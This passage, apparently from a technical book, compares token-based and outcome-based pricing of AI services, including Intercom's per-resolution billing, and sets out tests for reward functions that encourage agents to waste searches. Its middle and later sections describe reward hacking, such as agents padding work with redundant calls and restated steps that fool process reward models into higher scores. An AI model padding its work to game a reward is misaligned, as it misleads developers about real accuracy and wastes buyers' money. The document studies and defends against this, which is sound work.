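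But suppose the buyer needs only one success, such as a proof of a theorem, and leaves after getting it. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses. It spends an average of 44.3 to reach the first success with Opus (27.03 / 0.61) and 16.1 with Sonnet, so it prefers Sonnet whatever the buyer pays. Sonnet is the efficient choice if failed attempts do no harm and are easy to spot, but the buyer loses when it has to check each failure or can't wait for the retries.

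Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because a buyer that leaves at the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to use a good model. Velasevic and colleagues instead base the final payment on how likely the whole record of passes and failures would be under each model. The provider then prefers the better model no matter when the buyer stops.

A provider also decides how long its model works on each task. Sreenivas and Larson give the provider a fixed share of the value of the result and let it choose both the model and the number of tokens. A provider paid this way tends to do too little work, whereas one paid by the token tends to do too much. In the example of the sixteen searches, a provider that received half the value of a right answer and paid for its own searches would stop after three searches, although the best number is four.

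Sreenivas and Larson tested their theory with a simple learning program that chose between two Llama models for mathematics problems. They expected it to switch to the larger model when its share reached 37 percent, and it switched at about 41 percent. They had set the token costs themselves, and the work was graded against a separate answer key at no charge. The result therefore shows that a program can learn to respond to such a contract, but not that real buyers and providers would do well under one.

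### Customer-service agents at 99 cents a case

Few companies sell AI by the result. In September 2026, Gupta reviewed the public pricing of 52 products from companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI firms (*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, 2026). Only 29 had prices or pricing models that could be classified. The most common arrangement was a subscription with a usage limit, used by 16 products. Only one company, Sierra, charged by outcome, and it didn't publish its rates.

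Gupta found three more examples among nine products he had picked for their unusual pricing. All four examples served customer-service departments, where sellers and buyers can more easily agree on what counts as a finished case. One of them, Salesforce's Agentforce, originally charged by the conversation, which is closer to an output than an outcome. In 2025 Salesforce also began offering payment per action.

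The best-documented example of charging by the result is Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution, whether confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed if the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, and assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Under the terms on Fin's website, Fin must have given an actual answer, a follow-up question counts as asking for more help, and the buyer pays only once per conversation.

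The main dispute is over customers who leave without saying anything. Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations, and of the customers who leave silently, half have found their answer and half have given up.

| How the conversation ends | Conversations | Charge | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms | 300 | $297 | 300 |
| Customer leaves silently | 400 | $396 | 200 |
| Customer asks for more help | 300 | $0 | 0 |
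| Total | 1,000 | $693 | 500 |

The buyer pays $1.39 for each problem solved, not $0.99. Counting only confirmations would instead undercount solved problems, because many satisfied customers don't reply. Intercom would then have to charge $2.31 per confirmation to earn the same amount.

Even companies in the business differ on when buyers pay for Intercom's Fin agent. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that buyers pay only when a customer confirms the answer. Intercom's own terms contradict this, although Stripe handles Intercom's billing. My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* objects that buyers pay when customers leave without responding and for some conversations that Fin hands to a person, and that Intercom's model determines which cases count. My AskAI sells a competing product, but Intercom's terms support its point about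 customers who leave without responding.

Gupta's more general criticism is that the buyer has to trust the provider's definition of success. He expects disputes when that definition changes or when it is unclear who solved the problem. He recommends that every charge come with evidence the customer can see and a record of which definition applied. Gupta works at Stripe but wrote independently and left the company out of the study.

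Under its terms, Intercom earns 99 cents when a frustrated customer leaves but nothing when that customer asks for a person, so it has a reason to make human staff hard to reach. A buyer can guard against this by controlling how customers reach a person, contacting a random sample of the customers who left silently, and refusing to pay if a customer returns with the same problem within a week.

The stakes are higher in sales work, where Intercom charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin classifies as meeting the client's criteria and $0.99 for each one it rejects. Intercom therefore earns $9 more from a doubtful case if Fin classifies it as qualified. The client can write precise criteria, but it should also check how many of the prospects Fin qualifies are accepted by its sales staff.

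### The case for paying by the token

Billing by the token is simple because the provider and customer don't have to agree on what success means or who caused it. It also tracks the provider's costs, since generating twice as many tokens uses about twice as much energy.

Those costs are hard to predict when an agent works over many steps. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, all from 2025, attempt 500 programming problems four times each. On average, a model's most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and some attempts used 30 times as many tokens as others at the same problem. Experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. The models' forecasts of their own use were too low, and at best moderately correlated with actual use.

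A provider that charged a fixed amount per repaired fault would bear the risk that a repair costs more than expected. A large provider can absorb random variation, because expensive and cheap attempts average out over thousands of tasks. But averaging doesn't help if buyers with vague or unusually hard tasks tend to choose the fixed price. The provider would then have to charge everyone more, as contractors do when a government wants a fixed price for vague work. With billing by the token, a buyer who describes a task badly pays for the extra attempts, and the buyer is usually the one who can improve the description.

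In the same study, when a model attempted the same problem several times, its success rate stopped rising beyond a moderate level of spending. In the most expensive attempts, the model often reread and re-edited the same files. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on those that all of them could. A buyer who pays by the token bears all of these costs, including those caused by the provider's model rather than the task.

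Many buyers can't choose between paying by the token and paying by the result. *Teaming Up with AI* predicts that if a few providers dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results. Smaller buyers can still set a spending limit for each task. They can also give two providers the same sample of their own work and compare the total bill per accepted result. This would expose a provider that charges less per token but uses twice as many tokens.

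## Testing a reward for waste before and during training

A developer who writes the reward can test it for waste before training starts, using only some finished attempts and the program that scores them. A buyer of AI services, by contrast, can only compare bills and results.

### The padding test

The padding test adds useless work to a finished attempt, leaves the answer alone and scores the attempt again.

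1. Collect attempts with right answers and attempts with wrong ones, at low, middling and high levels of use.
2. Make several copies of each. In one, repeat a search the agent has already made. In another, add a search on an irrelevant subject. In a third, restate a step of the reasoning in more words.
3. Score the originals and the copies with the complete reward, including every bonus, cap and penalty.
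4. Add more padding and score again, until the attempts reach the limit on use.
5. Compare the scores separately for right and wrong answers and for each level of use.

If the score rises, the reward encourages padding. This check answers the last question of the four-part contract test, which is whether the reward rises with resource use when the result stays the same. An unchanged score is not a pass, because it means the reward doesn't penalize padding. The recall reward for chemistry questions gave nothing for a repeated call, yet the agent trained on it made 18 calls per question.

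The following invented reward illustrates the method. A right answer adds 1. Each of the first ten searches adds 0.02, whether or not the answer is right. Each exact repeat of an earlier search subtracts 0.05. If the answer is right, every search after the twelfth also subtracts 0.03.

| Original attempt | Score | Change after 3 repeated searches | Change after 3 new but irrelevant searches |
|---|---|---|---|
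| Right, 3 searches | 1.06 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Wrong, 3 searches | 0.06 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Right, 9 searches | 1.18 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| Wrong, 9 searches | 0.18 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| Right, 12 searches | 1.20 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, 12 searches | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0 |

A developer who tested only repeated searches, or only right answers with 12 searches, would conclude that padding always lowers the score. The irrelevant searches reveal the bonus when the agent makes fewer searches, and the last row shows that a failing agent can keep searching without lowering its score. Restricting the bonus to right answers would still leave the gain of 0.06 in the first row.

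Verma also recommends scoring a few good, bad and nearly right answers made by hand, because once training has begun, it is hard to tell a faulty reward from a failure to learn.

### Padding that fools a scoring model

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on five process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They inserted steps that restated or rechecked earlier work into maths solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error, and counted how often the score rose by more than 10 percent. The rate was 47.6 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 38.8 percent for DeepSeek's model and 22.4 percent for Math-Shepherd. The lowest rate, 1.9 percent, was for a model whose scores had little connection with correctness.

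When a model averages its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the score by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps).

If a solution's four steps average 0.6, adding four restatements that average 0.8 raises the average to 0.7. Padding can therefore improve the score of a doubtful solution if the added steps are safe.

This padding slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, but it raised the scores of more than a fifth of the solutions by over 10 percent. A developer should look at individual attempts as well as the average, because training reinforces the attempts whose scores rise.

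The padding should also look like real work. Restated steps weakened the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.128, while neutral filler weakened it by only 0.012. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives usable examples, such as a step that states its aim and repeats the equation before doing the same calculation.

Shihab and colleagues tested only maths problems and used fixed templates. A model in training will try many more variations, so the developer should repeat the padding test during training, starting with the attempts that score highest.

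### What to track during training

The training reward can rise without any increase in right answers. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards, with three runs of each. The first was given only for an exact match with the reference answer, the second was based on word overlap with it, and the third was also based on overlap but gave any well-formed answer at least 0.1. In the longest runs, the reward with the 0.1 minimum produced the highest training score, 0.358 against 0.314 for overlap alone, but a slightly lower rate of exact matches.

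A developer should therefore set aside a fixed group of questions and run the agent on them at regular intervals, recording four things:

- calls and tokens per correct answer, which are the totals over all attempts divided by the number of right answers;
- the share of calls that repeat an earlier call;
- the share of attempts that reach the limit without an answer;
- accuracy under several limits, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 searches.

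Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, combine searches and tokens into one measure of resource use. They add the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search, then divide the total by the number of correct responses. When they raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy jumped with the first search and levelled off at about seven, while resource use per correct response kept rising.

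This ratio should be read alongside accuracy. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but doubled the cost per correct response, so judging by the ratio alone would favor never searching.

Half of Xie and colleagues' questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, have no answer, and the correct response is to decline. These questions make a useful control because a long search for an answer that does not exist is nearly always waste. The models declined them less often when they could search.

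Unfinished attempts can explain a fall in accuracy that looks like worse reasoning. On questions that required several facts, Jayadas and colleagues' models left 22.8 percent of attempts unfinished after training on exact matches, 12.7 percent after training on overlap and 5.0 percent after training with the minimum reward. The main problem for the models trained on exact matches was failing to finish, since they were the most accurate of the three among finished attempts with two searches.

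Ye and colleagues report that an agent that repeats a call near the end of an attempt often keeps repeating it until it reaches the limit. The reward may not be the cause. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a software agent that had lost all its earlier reasoning and tool results kept listing the same directory until it reached the limit in every run. It is worth reading a few of these attempts before changing the reward.

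Calls and turns need to be counted separately because some agents send several queries in one turn. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same questions and found that the least accurate agent sent 1.6 times as many queries as the most accurate but took three times as many turns.

To measure accuracy under several limits, the developer has to run the same questions under each limit. Sorting existing attempts by length isn't enough, because agents tend to search more on hard questions. In Jayadas and colleagues' study, finished attempts were most accurate at two searches, but this doesn't show that a third search did harm.

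The measures together separate three situations that can look alike on a graph of average use:

| Measure | Over-use | Too little use | Harder training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls on the fixed questions | Rise | Fall or stay low | Stay about the same |
| Accuracy on the fixed questions | Stays flat | Falls or stops improving | Stays about the same |
| Calls per correct answer in training | Rise | Often fall | Rise |
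| Share of repeated calls | Usually rises | Stays low | Changes little |
| Accuracy with half the usual number of calls | Changes little | Falls | Falls |
| Accuracy when the developer requires another search | Changes little | Rises | Changes little |

### Search counts that looked like diligence

*What Broke & Why* describes an agent that Verma trained on accuracy alone. On a dashboard, the agent's redundant queries looked like thorough work, but accuracy did not rise with them.

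The agent was a model with 4 billion parameters that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Verma trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and stopped this run at about step 600. The account is a practitioner's description of a failure and gives no search counts, so it doesn't measure how large the failure was. Two larger evaluations of the project's best agent disagree, with average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and the book doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

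The reward in that run was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. Jayadas and colleagues used the same kind of reward, also with no penalty for searching. In their longest run, searches fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question. They suspect that their limit of 8,192 tokens acted as a hidden penalty, because an attempt that reached it received no reward.

Verma's agent had the opposite problem under another reward, which added points for answers that drew on the retrieved text and deducted points for searches, repeats and faulty calls, whether or not the answer was right. Between steps 500 and 1,000, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent, while the training reward reached about 0.50. The agent made only about one search per question, which would have looked efficient.

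The padding test would have missed this failure because the reward already penalized searches. A companion test, in which the developer replaces the right answer in a finished attempt with a wrong one, would have caught it. If the score falls only a little, the agent can get most of the reward without being right.

As a remedy, Verma multiplied all the extra terms by a factor that is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a completely right one. That removed the points for wrong answers but also the deductions, so a failing agent could search without penalty. Padding the wrong answers with extra searches would reveal this.

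A test of about 36 questions is too small to tell a developer whether accuracy has stayed the same. In the same project, one version of the agent scored 66.7 percent on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6 percent on 500. Near 50 percent accuracy, the margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

### Deleting calls after training

Once training is over, the developer can find out which of the remaining calls matter.

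1. Choose an attempt with a right answer, and delete one call and its result.
2. Let the agent continue from that point, several times.
3. Run it the same number of times from the same point with nothing deleted.
4. If accuracy and the number of later calls are about the same, leave the call out and try the next one.

The runs with nothing deleted show how much the answers vary by chance. The later calls matter because an agent can make up for a deletion with extra work, as the software agents in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* did. A call found to be removable should stay deleted while the next one is tested. If two searches found the same fact, deleting either one alone does no harm, so testing each separately would wrongly mark both as waste.

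Erasing a result from the record without rerunning the later steps can mislead, because those steps may already contain the result's information. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scored the value of a sensor-reading tool at 1.86 when the later steps were rerun and 0.55 when they were not.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted one document at a time from a search agent's results and reran the rest of the attempt. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage looked useless on its own because it didn't mention a party, but it gave the agent the governor's name, Linda Lingle, for the next search. Of 23,322 documents, 35.7 percent helped the agent even though they looked useless to a model that read each one in isolation. With a different measure of apparent usefulness, the share was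 27.2 percent. The study covers only one fairly small agent, but it gives a good reason not to judge a call by whether its result contains the answer.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues against deleting steps at all, because deletion puts the agent in a situation that would not normally arise. It recommends letting the agent choose the step again and comparing what follows. The objection is fair when the goal is to explain an agent's decision, but if the agent makes the same search again, the developer learns nothing about whether the agent could have done without that search.

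A judge model takes less compute than all these runs, but the developer should check some of its verdicts by deleting the calls. In a sample from Ye and colleagues, one judge classed 68 percent of the calls as removable. *AdaVDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions about videos, counts a call as necessary if it brings useful information that the model can't recover without it. Giving weight to necessity in training raised the share of necessary calls from about 54 to 75 percent on two tests.

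Sorting unnecessary tool calls by kind makes it easier to choose a remedy. Long and colleagues separate them into repeated calls, calls for something the question doesn't need, calls to the wrong tool, and calls whose results go unused. In their trained agent, calls to the wrong tool were the most common kind, and a stronger penalty for repeats would not fix those.

### From symptom to first change

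| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Padding raises the score of right and wrong answers | A bonus for each unit of use | Remove the bonus, or end it once the agent can use the tool |
| Padding raises only the score of wrong answers | A penalty for failure that shrinks with length | Give wrong answers the same reward at every length |
| Padding leaves the score unchanged, and use rises while accuracy stays flat | A free resource | Charge its real cost |
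| Calls and accuracy fall together | A charge that is too high or starts too early, or a tool the agent can't yet use | Lower or delay the charge, or train on worked examples first |
| The agent repeats a call until the limit and never answers | Missing tool results, or no reward for finishing | Check what the agent can see, then reward the final answer |
| Training reward rises while accuracy on the fixed questions falls | Extra terms that pay for wrong answers | Pay those terms only for right answers |
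| Wrong answers to the same questions keep getting longer, though padding doesn't raise their score | Division by length in the training method | Divide by a fixed number |
| A judge scores restated answers higher | A preference for length | Have the judge count each required fact once |
| Calls per correct answer rise in training but not on the fixed questions | Harder tasks | Leave the reward alone and check that the limit is high enough |

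Changing one thing at a time and repeating the padding test after each change shows whether the remedy has opened another gap.

### What the tests miss

The deletion test can wrongly flag a valuable precaution, such as a security scan, as waste, so the developer should list such checks beforehand and exclude them. The padding test covers only the kinds of padding that someone thought to try.

A larger problem is that all these tests assume the outcome measure is right. Suppose a developer grades research reports by the number of well-supported claims, and the agent makes 60 searches to write a report with 40 such claims when the client needs only five. Adding an irrelevant search doesn't raise the score, removing a useful one lowers it, and the number of searches per claim looks reasonable. The reward therefore passes the tests, even though most of the agent's work was unnecessary.

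To find this kind of waste, the developer has to look at how clients use the work. They could ask clients which claims they used, or give some clients a report with only five claims and see whether they make worse decisions than those who received all 40.
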